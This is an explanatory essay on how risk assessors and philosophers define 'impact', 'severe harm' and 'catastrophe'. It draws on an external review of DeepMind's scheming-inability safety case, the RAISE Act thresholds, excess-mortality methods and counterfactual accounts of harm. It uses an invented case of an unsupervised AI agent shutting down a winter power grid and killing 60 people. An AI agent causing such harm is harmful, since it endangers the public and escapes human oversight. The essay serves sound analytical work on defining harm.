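# Defining impact: what makes an outcome significant enough to count as catastrophic

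## What a definition of impact has to settle

The impact of an event or action is how much difference it makes. People who assess risks for governments, insurers and AI companies call some outcomes "high-impact" and reserve stronger words, such as "severe" and "catastrophic", for the worst. These words have no agreed meaning. Philosophers disagree about whether an important event is one that causes a great deal or one that changes how much value the world contains. Officials and companies that share the broad idea still set the threshold for catastrophe at very different amounts of harm.

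In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause "severe harm" by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined theafety case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reported that the case did not define severe harm.

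*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". This excludes harms that happen regularly, such as a self-driving car crash, since human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. A disaster that permanently destroys humanity would qualify. The paper says that society, rather than DeepMind, should decide where the line falls between these cases.

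Barrett and colleagues answered that until society reaches a consensus, the company has to state what scale of harm its argument covers, since nobody can review a safety claim without knowing what "safe" means in it. Their own definition is more than $1 billion of economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based it on two sources, both of which refer to harm from a single incident. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses figures of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. On a scale from the National Protective Security Authority, a British government body, "severe" means an economic impact in the billions of pounds, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

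The reviewers' annex attributes the New York law to the city instead of the state, cites Wikipedia for it, and gives no reference for the British scale. The main text turns the floor of 100 deaths into a range, "100–1000 deaths", which, read literally, excludes an incident that killed 5,000. The two sources also disagree. An explosion that killed 80 people and destroyed little of value would meet New York's threshold but not the reviewers' own. These faults are small and most of the review does not depend on them, but it is striking that six competent people had to assemble a threshold from a Wikipedia article and an unreferenced table.

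The reviewers seem to have the better case on this point. DeepMind's reluctance is understandable, since a company that announced how many deaths count as severe would seem to be deciding a public question in private. But a developer can state that its argument covers incidents with more than 100 deaths without claiming that society should use the same threshold. Outsiders can then check the claim, and anyone worried about smaller harms knows that the argument does not cover them.

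### Five choices

The reviewers had to make five choices to write their one sentence. Anyone who defines impact makes the same five, often without noticing: what has the impact, what baseline to compare it with, what quantity to measure, over what domain to measure it, and where to put the threshold.

An impact may come from an event (a blackout), an action (cutting a cable) or a technology (electric power, whose effects have spread over more than a century). The reviewers chose single incidents, which are easy to investigate, but this choice leaves out harm that builds up slowly. British officials faced this problem in the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's survey of dangers to the country. Their guidance, among the documents of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), separates discrete risks, such as an explosion at a gas pipeline, from chronic ones, such as modern slavery, whose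 effects accumulate without any one event. For a chronic risk, officials write the worst-case scenario as an increase or decrease over a stated period. They therefore assess how much the harm changes and give less attention to its level, however high.

A definition also has to settle whether impact belongs only to single actions. Shah and colleagues use the term "structural risks" for harms that arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behavior or one system's design. If impact belongs only to single actions, a harm of this kind can be enormous even though no action behind it has much impact.

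The baseline is the state we compare an outcome with. It is usually the past, inaction, or whatever would have happened otherwise, and these give different answers whenever the world was already changing. For example, if a river was already drying up when a dam was built, comparing its flow with the previous year's overstates how much water the dam takes from the valley.

Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, shows how much a death toll can depend on the method of counting. The first official report gave 64 deaths. A study commissioned by the Puerto Rican government later attributed 2,975 deaths to the storm. According to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, the first count was so low because Puerto Rico had not yet adopted the federal protocol for certifying deaths that a disaster causes directly or indirectly. A count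 based on death certificates includes a death only if a doctor linked it to the storm. The alternative is to count all deaths and subtract an estimate of how many would have occurred without the storm. This second method would include a patient who died because a ventilator lost power, whom the certificate count might miss.

Nobody can observe how many people would have died anyway, so researchers have to model it. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* combined 16 forecasting models to estimate how many people in each county would have died without the cyclone, in the month it struck and the month after, and compared the estimate with the actual death rates. It also notes that official counts for Maria were up to 70 times lower than the total of excess deaths. With 64 as the official count, that ratio implies a toll near 4,500, well above the commissioned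 study's 2,975. A review of the various estimates put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500, after accounting for people who left the island following the storm. Agreeing to count excess deaths therefore removes the largest disagreement about Maria, but leaves a smaller one about how many people would have died without the storm.

Puerto Rico was an easy case because the disaster was sudden and good death records existed from before it. *Inferring the impact of humanitarian responses on population mortality* lists the problems that arise elsewhere: the last census may be decades old, death rates may differ widely within one country, or a new emergency may arrive in the middle of an old one. Somalia has had droughts on top of some thirty years of insecurity. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* takes two periods without drought and with relatively low death rates, January 2015 to July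 2016 and January 2020 to July 2021, and uses each in turn as the baseline. The two periods mark the extremes of mortality outside drought, so the result is a range of death tolls, which seems the honest way to present it. Both baselines include the deaths that insecurity causes in ordinary years, because the researchers wanted to measure the toll of drought alone.

A definition can also imply a baseline without stating it. When Shah and colleagues exclude harms that happen regularly, they are in effect comparing each new harm with what society already tolerates. If deadly blackouts became monthly, they would no longer count as severe harms, even though each would kill as many people as before.

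A definition also has to settle which quantities to measure. These could be deaths, injuries, money, rights or lost opportunities, and most definitions use several. The reviewers and the New York State Legislature both joined theirs with "or", which keeps a definition simple but does not combine different harms into a total. An incident with 90 deaths and $900 million in losses is below both of the reviewers' thresholds, while one with 101 deaths and no other damage qualifies. Severity scales that cover many kinds of harm have to rank unlike things side by side. The scale for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists injuries without loss of life, a city-wide power outage, election interference and losses of $10,000 to $1 million as "minor", though many readers would put at least one of these at a different level.

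The domain is the person, group, place or period in which one looks for the difference. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security led an exercise to identify the incidents that most threaten the nation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that a flood, earthquake or cyberattack on physical infrastructure counted as a "national-level event" if it caused direct economic losses above $100 million, while a cyberattack on data had to cause losses of $1 billion or more. A flood that costs $100 million might ruin the county where it happens but would probably not appear in a history of the century. The reviewers' definition and DeepMind's phrase may concern different domains, because a hundred deaths are a disaster for a town, but it is far from obvious that they "significantly harm humanity".

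Finally, a definition has to set a threshold, the point on the scale from which a stronger word applies. "Severe" begins above 100 deaths for the reviewers and at 700 in the six-level scale of *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). OpenAI, in a framework that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, uses the word for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two people can therefore agree on the baseline and on every fact about an accident but disagree about whether it was severe.

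### Value and probability

All the accounts of impact use some terms from ethics and decision theory. Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself, and instrumental value is the value it has as a means to something else. Electricity in a hospital ward has instrumental value because it helps relieve patients' pain, and that relief has intrinsic value. The distinction guards against counting part of a loss twice, as happens when someone adds the value of lost electricity to the value of the health it would have protected. Money is valuable almost entirely as a means, yet the definitions above set it beside deaths as though both had the same kind of value. One can defend this by treating money as a rough stand-in for suffering that nobody has traced person by person.

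Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For instance, a 1 percent chance of 5,000 deaths amounts to 50 expected deaths. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this idea to AI-assisted cyberattacks. DeepMind bases its threshold for this danger on the additional harm expected, while OpenAI bases its own on what a model can do, so the same model can cross OpenAI's threshold but not DeepMind's. The paper proposes converting evidence about a model's abilities into "expected annual harm" under stated conditions of release. A common unit makes comparison possible, but it treats 50 certain deaths and a 1 percent chance of 5,000 as equal, and someone defining catastrophe may well consider the difference between them essential.

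We can judge something ex ante, by the probabilities before the results are known, or ex post, by what happened. A driver who races through a red light and hits nobody has done something dangerous ex ante but harmless ex post. New York's RAISE Act uses both kinds of judgment. Its amended wording is final and takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature used its figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define a catastrophic *risk*, which must be "foreseeable and material" and is therefore judged ex ante. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", including harm from the "materialization" of such a risk, which is judged ex post. It is not quite clear how the two fit together. Suppose that an accident could foreseeably have killed hundreds but killed ten. On a strict reading,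 the catastrophic risk did not materialize, because fewer than 50 people came to harm, though on a looser reading it did and the developer was lucky that so few died. Barrett and colleagues did not distinguish risk from harm when they summarized the law as a definition of catastrophic "harm".

### The power-grid example

We can compare the accounts of impact using an invented case. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own, shuts down a regional power grid in winter while running without human supervision. Sixty people die, property damage comes to $1.2 billion, and power returns after three weeks. Without the agent, the group that launched it would have had a 30 percent chance of causing the same harm.

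Even if these figures are exact and the shutdown caused all 60 deaths, so that the counting problem in Puerto Rico does not arise, a definition still has to settle what had the impact and what to compare the outcome with. The impact might be that of the blackout, the group's decision to launch the agent, or the technology that made such an agent possible. One could compare the three weeks with the weeks before them, with a winter in which the group did nothing, or with a winter in which the group had no agent and tried something else. The 30 percent chance matters only for the last comparison. Judging the launch ex ante also requires the probability, at the moment of launch, that the agent would bring down the grid, which the example does not give.

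## Causal reach or difference in value

When we ask how much difference the blackout made, we could be asking how many things it changed or how much good or bad it did. Philosophers have argued about this under the name of importance, often when discussing whether humanity matters in a universe so much larger than the Earth. The cosmic cases are useful even for assessing a blackout, because they separate the number of effects an event has from the good or harm it does. On Earth the two usually go together, and an event that does great harm nearly always has many effects.

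If we define an important event as one that makes a difference, even a sneeze is important. Requiring the difference to be important makes the definition circular, as Harry Frankfurt noted in *The importance of what we care about* (1982). Frankfurt proposed instead that a thing is important to a person only if it makes a difference that the person cares about. On this view, however, a famine abroad has no importance to someone who cares about nobody there. Other philosophers have tried to say which differences count without referring to what anyone cares about.

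### What kind of difference

On the causal impact view, a thing is important to the extent that it influences what happens. Nick Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, gives the example of a tropical storm that meets a body of warm, moist air 50 miles offshore, becomes a hurricane and strikes land where no people or animals live. Meteorologists could correctly call the air significant in forming the hurricane, although nobody was better or worse off. Hughes thinks that people who feel insignificant under the night sky are noticing how little they can influence. His evidence is that writers who describe the feeling, from Pascal to John Updike, dwell on distances and spans of time. They do not mention other civilizations, though one would expect them to if they were worried about how humanity's value compares with everyone else's.

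On the combined view, something is important only if it has causal influence and its effects make things considerably better or worse. Guy Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* (2021), finds this view in Robert Nozick and David Benatar. Nozick wrote that an important event has "effects that matter", and Benatar's examples of important lives include Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, who changed a great deal and did enormous harm. This is probably the definition most people would give, since nearly every famous example fits it.

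Kahane drops the causal requirement. On his value impact view, how important a thing is relative to a domain depends on "how much difference it makes to overall intrinsic value in this domain", compared with the other things there. The greater this difference, the more attention and concern the thing merits.

Importance is therefore relative to a domain. A slip of the tongue that offends a client can be important for the sale and for the speaker's career, but no newspaper or historian will cover it. As Kahane observed in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), a tragedy that fills pages of the Didcot Gazette might get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England. The tragedy is equally bad in each case, even though its importance differs.

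Importance also depends on what else the domain contains. Ben Jonson would have been a far more important figure in English culture if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson had written the same plays and influenced the same people. Kahane's *Importance, Fame, And Death* compares "important" with "small", because nobody can tell whether an object is small for a room by measuring only the object. It also gives the example of a disfiguring skin condition that is a major fact in someone's life until a catastrophic plague arrives.

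To be important, something must make a difference in intrinsic value, but it usually does so through its effects. The killing of Archduke Franz Ferdinand was presumably bad in itself, yet it is important almost entirely because of the upheaval that followed. Importance depends on how much something changes the overall balance of good and bad, so a cure and a massacre can be equally important.

Kahane admits that judging importance by the balance of good and harm creates a difficulty. Napoleon did much of both, and if they cancel out, he made no overall difference to value and would count as unimportant, which is absurd. Kahane suggests that Napoleon still made a great difference to which good and bad things existed, but is not sure that this solves the problem. A blackout that killed 60 people and led to safety rules that saved 60 others would also count as unimportant. Anyone who wants to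 record such an event as high-impact has to report the good and the harm separately, not just the balance.

The final part of the definition, about attention and concern, separates this kind of importance from a descriptive kind. A cogwheel is important for the working of a clock, but its importance is a reason to look after it only for someone who wants the clock to work. Hughes's body of warm air is important in the same way to someone explaining the hurricane. Events that are important in Kahane's sense call for attention whatever one's goals are, though not from everybody. He thinks he can justifiably remain ignorant of immensely important events in Moldovan history.

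### Lifeless planets and tiny spots

Hughes supports the causal view with a thought experiment. He doubts that we would still feel insignificant if we could steer distant stars and bend the course of the universe to fit our purposes. Kahane replies that mentioning our purposes brings value into the test, because people with such powers would use them for things that have value, such as settling other planets or making art on an astronomical scale. To test causal reach alone, we need a case where nothing of value is at stake, so Kahane imagines a device that changes the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies where no life exists or ever could. The device's reach is enormous, but nobody has any reason to move a planet one way instead of another. If it was pointless for Sisyphus to roll one rock up a hill, it is equally pointless to roll billions across the universe.

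This seems to rule out causal reach as a measure of what deserves concern. The AI researcher Alexander Turner ties impact to agents' goals, so on his account the device would matter to an agent whose goals involved the planets' positions, as someone's might. But Hughes himself holds that power is valuable only as a means, and that despairing over our lack of power over the cosmos is a form of narcissism. His remaining disagreement with Kahane is mostly about why people feel small, a psychological question that a definition of impact doesn't need to answer. In practice, impact shouldn't be measured by counting changes, because an AI agent that renamed every file on a million abandoned computers would change a great deal without harming anyone.

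The planet-moving device doesn't refute the combined view, because that view also requires a difference in value. But the view has trouble with value confined to one small place. If a tiny spot contained infinite value and had no effect on anything outside itself, it would have no importance at all on the combined view.

Kahane also gives a more familiar case, in which a modestly pleasant life ends with a short period of extraordinary suffering. The suffering cannot affect the years before it, and the person dies before it can affect any later ones, yet any account of that life would have to include it. A defender of the combined view might reply that the suffering caused the life as a whole to go worse. But if this counts as a causal effect on the whole, then whatever happens on Earth has a causal effect on the universe as a whole, and the combined view no longer conflicts with Kahane's.

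Kahane's literary example is weaker than his example of the dying person's agony, because it assumes that unread novels have great value in themselves, which many people would deny. Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his work, and Kahane holds that if Brod had obeyed, Kafka would still have been an extraordinarily important literary figure, though nobody would have known about him.

Reach still seems to matter because, in a world of billions of people, hardly anyone can make a large difference to value without affecting many of them. But wider reach adds to importance only if it includes more that is of value. Kahane remarks that the mayor of New York City is more important than the governor of Alaska. Alaska covers a far larger area, but far fewer people live there.

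### Alone in the universe

If a thing can be important without causal reach, humanity might matter on the largest scale without ever leaving the Earth. Kahane calls the reasoning for this the Solitary Significance Argument:

1. The importance of a thing relative to a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the domain's overall intrinsic value, compared with other things there. (This is the value impact view.)
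2. So a thing's importance on the cosmic scale depends on how much difference it makes to the overall intrinsic value of the entire universe, compared with other things.
3. If only one thing in the universe has intrinsic value, the value of the universe just is the value of that thing, which therefore makes the greatest possible difference.
4. Life on Earth has intrinsic value.
5. So if nothing outside the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth is important on the cosmic scale.

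The conclusion is conditional on there being no other intelligent life, and nobody knows whether that is so. If intelligent life is common, Kahane thinks we almost certainly have no cosmic importance. Pessimists can accept the fourth premise, since it allows the value of life on Earth to be negative. The argument also concerns life on Earth as a whole. A single person gains little importance from the absence of aliens, because they already share the planet with billions of others.

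The condition could fail even in a universe without other living things. Some philosophers have thought that natural beauty has value even when nobody sees it. If the Grand Canyon has such value, so do trillions of canyons on other planets, and together they might outweigh everything on Earth. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane finds it absurd to feel insignificant because there are so many canyons. He proposes that canyons have value only when someone contemplates them, or else that their value is of a lower order, so no amount of it could outweigh the value of thinking and feeling beings. Both proposals are plausible, but they are extra assumptions.

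Benatar argues for the opposite conclusion. His premise is that nothing we do on Earth has any causal effect beyond it. He infers that we have no significant impact on the broader universe, and therefore that earthly life has no significance beyond our planet. Kahane notes that the premise is not quite true, because our radio signals and the Voyager probes have travelled beyond the solar system, and our descendants may one day explore the galaxy. These effects are small so far, however, and Kahane's main objection is that the inferences depend on two ambiguities.

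One ambiguity is in the phrase "broader universe", which can mean the universe as a whole, including the Earth, or only the other parts of it. Something can change a whole without affecting its other parts. Napoleon was important in European history even if his campaigns never touched some Finnish village. "Impact" is also ambiguous. It can mean a causal effect or any difference to a whole, including the difference a part makes simply by containing much of the whole's value. A profitable branch, for example, raises a company's total profit without affecting the other branches. Once we separate these meanings, Benatar's premise shows only that we have almost no causal effect on the rest of the universe, which Kahane never denied.

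Benatar has another objection that is harder to dismiss. Something can have the most value in the universe without having much. The bowhead whale may live for two centuries, but even if no animal anywhere lives longer, its lifespan is not immense on a cosmic scale. Kahane answers that we judge what counts as "much" by comparison, and that if we are alone, the value on Earth and the value of the universe are identical. This saves the argument, but it also implies that a universe inhabited only by a slug would contain something of the greatest possible cosmic importance. That may be acceptable if we only want to rank things within a domain, but to judge how bad a disaster was, we need to know the amount of value as well as its rank.

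### Shares of the world's value

Adam Lovett and Stefan Riedener (2019), in *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, defend a view that embraces this kind of consequence. They begin with a familiar experience in which you save a woman from starvation by giving a hundred dollars, then learn that millions of others are at risk, and what you did seems to matter less. Jonathan Glover called this a "context illusion", and Peter Singer, Peter Unger and William MacAskill have been just as dismissive. Lovett and Riedener think the core of the feeling may be right.

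They define the importance of something as the most that one may fittingly care about it. They also need a measure of how much a thing contains of whatever matters in itself, such as joy and suffering, and they call this its normative mass. Joy and suffering both add to it, so they do not cancel out as Napoleon's good and bad effects threatened to do. Proportionalism, their theory, makes the importance of a fact *f* its share of the normative mass of the whole universe, *U*:

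I(*f*) = NM(*f*) / NM(*U*)

The most natural rival leaves out the division, so that importance is simply NM(*f*).

The main argument for dividing is that people can care only so much. Suppose a world contains a famine with a mass of 3, a quarrel with a mass of 1, and nothing else that matters. If we should care about things in proportion to their mass, we may devote up to three quarters of our concern to the famine and a quarter to the quarrel. If a second, equally bad famine is added, the total rises to 7, and each famine may receive only three sevenths. Anyone who still devoted three quarters to the first famine would have too little left for the second one's share.

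This is a good argument about how to distribute limited concern. It does not show that the original famine has become less bad, and Lovett and Riedener say that importance in their sense does not measure what is worth promoting. They accept some startling results. For example, on their view, if a headache were the only thing that ever happened, it would be more important than a murder in a world as full of joy and suffering as ours.

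We can test the theory on a disaster that kills a million people, first in a world of 8 billion and then in one of 80 billion. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each death have as much mass as each life and ignore everything else. The disaster's share is 1/8,000 in the smaller world and 1/80,000 in the larger, so proportionalism makes it a tenth as important there. The ratio depends heavily on what goes into the total. If 100 billion lives from other times also count in both worlds, the shares become 1/108,000 and 1/180,000, and the disaster is 60 percent as important in the larger world as in the smaller. If the universe is full of intelligent life, the disaster is almost equally important in both. A proportionalist therefore cannot say how important any disaster is without estimating how much joy and suffering exists on other planets, which makes the measure hard to use.

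It is hard to believe that the million deaths matter less in the larger world in any way that should affect how we classify disasters. Kahane points out that a pain is exactly as bad in a vast universe as in a tiny one. Each victim likewise loses just as much by dying in a world with 72 billion more people.

Measuring the absolute loss in this way fits additive theories, which treat the value of a world as a sum. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas explain in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) that, on these theories, an intervention's effect on the world's value is proportional to the number of individuals it affects, other things being equal. Total utilitarianism is additive because it adds up everyone's welfare. If an event lowers the welfare of a million people by one unit each, the total falls by a million units however many other people there are.

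Tarsney and Thomas class average utilitarianism as non-additive. On this view, a world's value depends on its average welfare, which the same event lowers by 1/8,000 of a unit in the smaller world and 1/80,000 in the larger. An average utilitarian therefore has a reason, unrelated to the limits of human concern, to think the event does less damage in the larger world. So the case for absolute loss rests partly on a disputed theory of what makes a world good. It can also rest on the more modest claim that a disaster is bad because of what happens to its victims, which seems enough for someone who only needs to say how bad the disaster was.

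The two measures disagree less often than the example suggests. Within a single world, dividing everything by the same total leaves the order unchanged, so a proportionalist and someone who counts absolute losses will agree about which of two disasters is worse. Lovett and Riedener also insist on using the whole world as the total. They cite an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Bartels, who asked people to choose between a program that saved 225 of 230 lives at risk and one that saved 230 of 920. Almost half preferred the first. Lovett and Riedener count this as a mistake, because the program with the better percentage saves five fewer people.

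The measures can favor opposite choices when we do not know how large the world is. Suppose we think a world of 8 billion people and a world of 80 billion are equally likely, and a precaution would save 1 million people in the smaller world but kill 5 million in the larger. On average, it would kill 2 million more people than it saved. Yet if we average the shares, the precaution looks beneficial, because 1 million people are 1/8,000 of the smaller world while 5 million are only 1/16,000 of the larger. Lovett and Riedener describe a case with the same structure, in which a technology would do good if humanity is alone in the universe and bring terror to other worlds if it is not. They call choosing by average share "radical" and are unsure whether to accept it. Most people would consider an expected loss of 2 million lives reason enough to reject the precaution. New York's threshold is also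 absolute, so it would be the same in a state of any size.

### The blackout in a city and in world history

Suppose the power-grid attack blacked out a city of one million people and all 60 deaths occurred there. Three weeks without electricity would disrupt nearly everything people do there, so on the causal impact view the blackout is one of the most important events in the city's recent past. On that view, it would have been almost as important if everyone had left beforehand and nobody had been hurt, which is a good reason not to rely on the view.

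On the value impact view, the deaths and the suffering in the cold count directly, while the $1.2 billion counts only through what the lost property would have done for people. The blackout's importance then depends on what we compare it with. If 9,000 people die in the city in an ordinary year, 60 more is an increase of less than 1 percent, and heart disease kills far more than 60. But probably no other single event that year killed as many. Kahane's definition leaves open whether to compare the blackout only with other events or also with year-round causes of death, so an assessor has to decide. The combined view gives the same results, because the blackout did its harm through its effects across the whole city.

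On the value impact view, the blackout is close to negligible, because 60 deaths make almost no difference to the total good and bad in world history. Later effects could change this, as they did for the killing of Franz Ferdinand. If the attack led governments to ban unsupervised AI agents, and the ban prevented much worse attacks, historians might consider the blackout important, though nobody could know that in the week it happened.

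Proportionalism gives no separate measure of importance for the city. By the same simplified arithmetic, the 60 deaths are about one part in 133 million of a world of 8 billion, and they would be just as important if they had happened in 60 different countries. The absolute loss is 60 lives at either scale. Someone can therefore call the blackout a catastrophe for the city and a minor event in world history without contradicting herself, provided she names the domain each time.

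We have not yet accounted for the 30 percent chance that the group would have caused the same harm without the agent. For Kahane, the difference a thing makes can mean either the value it actually brings about or the value that would have been gained or lost had it not existed. The agent is responsible for all 60 deaths in the first sense, but its share is smaller if we compare the outcome with a winter in which the group had no agent, because some of those people might have died anyway.

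## Counterfactual harm: worse than what would have happened

To find out how many of the 60 deaths the agent made a difference to, we need a rule for comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent. Philosophers usually begin with the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an event harms a person overall if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, compares our world with the most similar possible world in which the event does not occur, and asks whether the person's life goes better there. How much better it goes is a natural measure of how much the event harmed her. The definition includes "overall" because most events are good in some ways and bad in others. A vaccination hurts for a moment but usually leaves people better off than they would have been without it.

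The counterfactual account explains how an early death can be bad for someone who feels nothing afterwards, since she loses the good years she would have had. It also fits the way researchers count excess deaths after a hurricane. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, Adam Wingårdh (2026) describes such accounts as still dominant and thinks the special cases critics usually raise against them have limited force. Those cases matter more when we assess attacks and accidents, where a second cause would often have done the harm if the first had not.

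### Second attackers and unwatered plants

Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* describes a coach who chokes a philosopher in a rage. The coach has been practicing anger management, and if he had not choked the philosopher, he would have dismembered him. The philosopher is better off than he would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual account the choking did him no overall harm. Philosophers call this preemption, because one event prevents another from doing the damage. It can also happen with two attackers. If a rival group would have shut down the grid an hour after the agent did, hardly anyone would have been better off without the agent's attack, so the account implies that the attack harmed hardly anyone.

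In cases of overdetermination, two sufficient causes operate at once. Suppose two groups attack the grid in the same second, and either attack alone would have brought it down and killed the same 60 people. On the counterfactual account, neither attack harmed them, because the other would have killed them anyway. Beebee and Kaiserman (*Causal Contribution in War*, 2020) think such cases are normal in modern conflicts. When a cabinet votes for war by a comfortable majority, no single minister's vote changes the result, and a munitions factory with 100 workers would run just as well with 99.

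The account finds too much harm in omissions. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) considers a case in which Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although Batman only failed to do him a favor. Ignoring omissions wouldn't solve this, because some do seem harmful. Gardner's *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences* describes someone who agrees to water a neighbor's plants and then lets them die. The plants would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, so a simple counterfactual test treats the two failures alike, although only the person who made the promise seems to have harmed the neighbor.

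### Changing the comparison

Some philosophers keep the comparison but change the baseline. Immerman proposes that you harm someone if you leave him worse off than if you had done nothing. (Designers of artificial agents have tried a similar baseline of inaction.) On this view the coach did harm the philosopher, because doing nothing would have left him in peace. The proposal also rightly implies that a man does not harm a sad friend by cheering her up with a few kind words when he would otherwise have taken her out for a meal. She is worse off than she would have been with the meal, but better off than if he had done nothing.

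This proposal has more difficulty with cases involving a second attacker, because he will attack even if the first one does nothing. Taken literally, it also implies that no one who does nothing causes harm, including the neighbor who forgot to water the plants.

Hanna's solution is to ask what would have happened if the person had not acted on the same basic intention. The coach meant to hurt the philosopher, so we ask what he would have done without that aim. Immerman replies that the coach might deludedly believe that beating people with a baseball bat improves their character. If he would otherwise have tried to "help" the philosopher this way, the choking does not count as harm under Hanna's test.

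Contextualists such as Justin Klocksiem think there may be no single answer to what would have happened otherwise, because the answer depends on the conversation in which someone asks. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* develops a related view, on which a situation raises a question about what is good for someone, and only some of the alternatives are relevant to that question. This is probably the most useful reply for people who assess risks, since it requires them to state their baseline, although it doesn't settle which baseline they should choose.

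Derek Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. On his account, the group responsible is the smallest group such that the victims would have escaped if all its members had acted differently. This gives the right answer for the two simultaneous attacks, because 60 people would have lived if neither group had attacked. It works less well for the rivals who were waiting to attack an hour later. The blackout would have happened unless both the attackers and the rivals had acted differently, so the rivals count as part of the group that did the harm, even though they never touched the grid.

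### Harm without the counterfactual

We could instead compare the victim's condition with how she was before. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2024) gives a counterexample to this before-and-after account. A woman takes a medication before she becomes pregnant, and it causes her child to be born with a painful condition. The child was never better off, so the account implies that he suffers no harm.

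On non-comparative accounts, harm is a bad state to be in, regardless of what came before or would have happened otherwise. Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman have defended versions of this view, and Harman's examples of bad states include disease and disability. Shiffrin's concern is that preventing harm seems to matter more morally than providing benefits of the same size, which is puzzling if harm and benefit are only movements down and up a single scale. The non-comparative account correctly implies that the child with the painful condition is harmed. But Unruh also imagines an exceptional athlete who takes a drug that greatly reduces her ability while leaving it well above average. She has surely been harmed, even though she is not in a bad state.

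Unruh therefore combines the two accounts. On her hybrid view, someone suffers a harm if she is worse off than she was before or if her well-being is negative. Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg object that this leaves out death, because a dead person has no level of well-being. One of Unruh's several replies is to concede that death, strictly speaking, only prevents benefits. Another is that losing the prospect of a continued life already makes a person worse off than before. The first reply would be awkward for anyone assessing a disaster, because they would have to count the cold that survivors endured as harm but the 60 deaths only as prevented benefits.

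Unruh's account explains what it is to suffer a harm but leaves open what it is to inflict one. On Gardner's causal account, to harm someone is to cause a harm for her. Gardner still uses a counterfactual to identify which states are harms. A state is a harm for you if you would have been better off in some respect had you existed without it. But an act harms you only if it causes such a state.

The difference matters for effects on future people. Gardner imagines a technology whose waste will give people cancer two centuries from now. Using it also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who get cancer would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, they are no worse off than if we had not used the technology. Gardner answers that using the technology causes their cancer but is only a condition of their existence, just as striking a match causes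 it to light while oxygen is only a condition.

Gardner's second version of the case concerns individual users. If between 25,000 and 50,000 people use the technology, exactly 1,000 future people will get cancer. Since 36,703 others are already going to use it, one more user makes no difference to anybody. Gardner still thinks that each user has a reason to refrain, grounded in the harm the users cause. All of this depends on the distinction between causes and conditions, and Gardner deliberately leaves it to others to say what causation is.

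Ben Bradley reviewed the competing accounts in 2012 and concluded that moral philosophers should stop using the concept of harm. In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he calls it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommends replacing it with better-behaved notions. Folland defends the concept against such doubts in *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025). Bradley's advice would be hard for legislators to follow, since Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act.

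Bradley may well be right that no single definition of "harm" can do everything we want. But the counterexamples mostly show that the counterfactual account is a poor test of who harmed whom. If a rival group would have caused the same blackout an hour later, the first attack made little difference to the outcome, even though its victims have a right to complain. Someone measuring impact can therefore still compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and judge responsibility separately.

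### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the counterfactual account into a formula that a machine could use. It begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom die of the disease. The second cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Since 80 percent of patients recover with either treatment, recovery rates don't distinguish the two. Doctors prefer the first because it doesn't kill anyone who would have lived without it.

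For discrete outcomes, their definition of the harm done by an action is:

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *a* is the action taken, *x* the circumstances and *y* the outcome. The default action, *ā*, is the comparison, such as giving no treatment, and *y′* is an outcome the default might have had. *P* is the probability that the default would have led to *y′*, given what actually happened, and *U* is how good the result is for the person affected. Taking the maximum with zero counts only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default as harm. A matching formula for benefit counts the cases in which she would have done worse.

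Both treatments raise the survival rate from 50 to 80 percent. The first has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of zero. The second kills 20 percent of patients, half of whom would have survived without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1, against an expected benefit of 0.4. Richens and colleagues prove that the benefit minus the harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between the treatments. They suggest subtracting a penalty, *λh*, from the utility, where *λ* expresses how averse to harm the agent should be.

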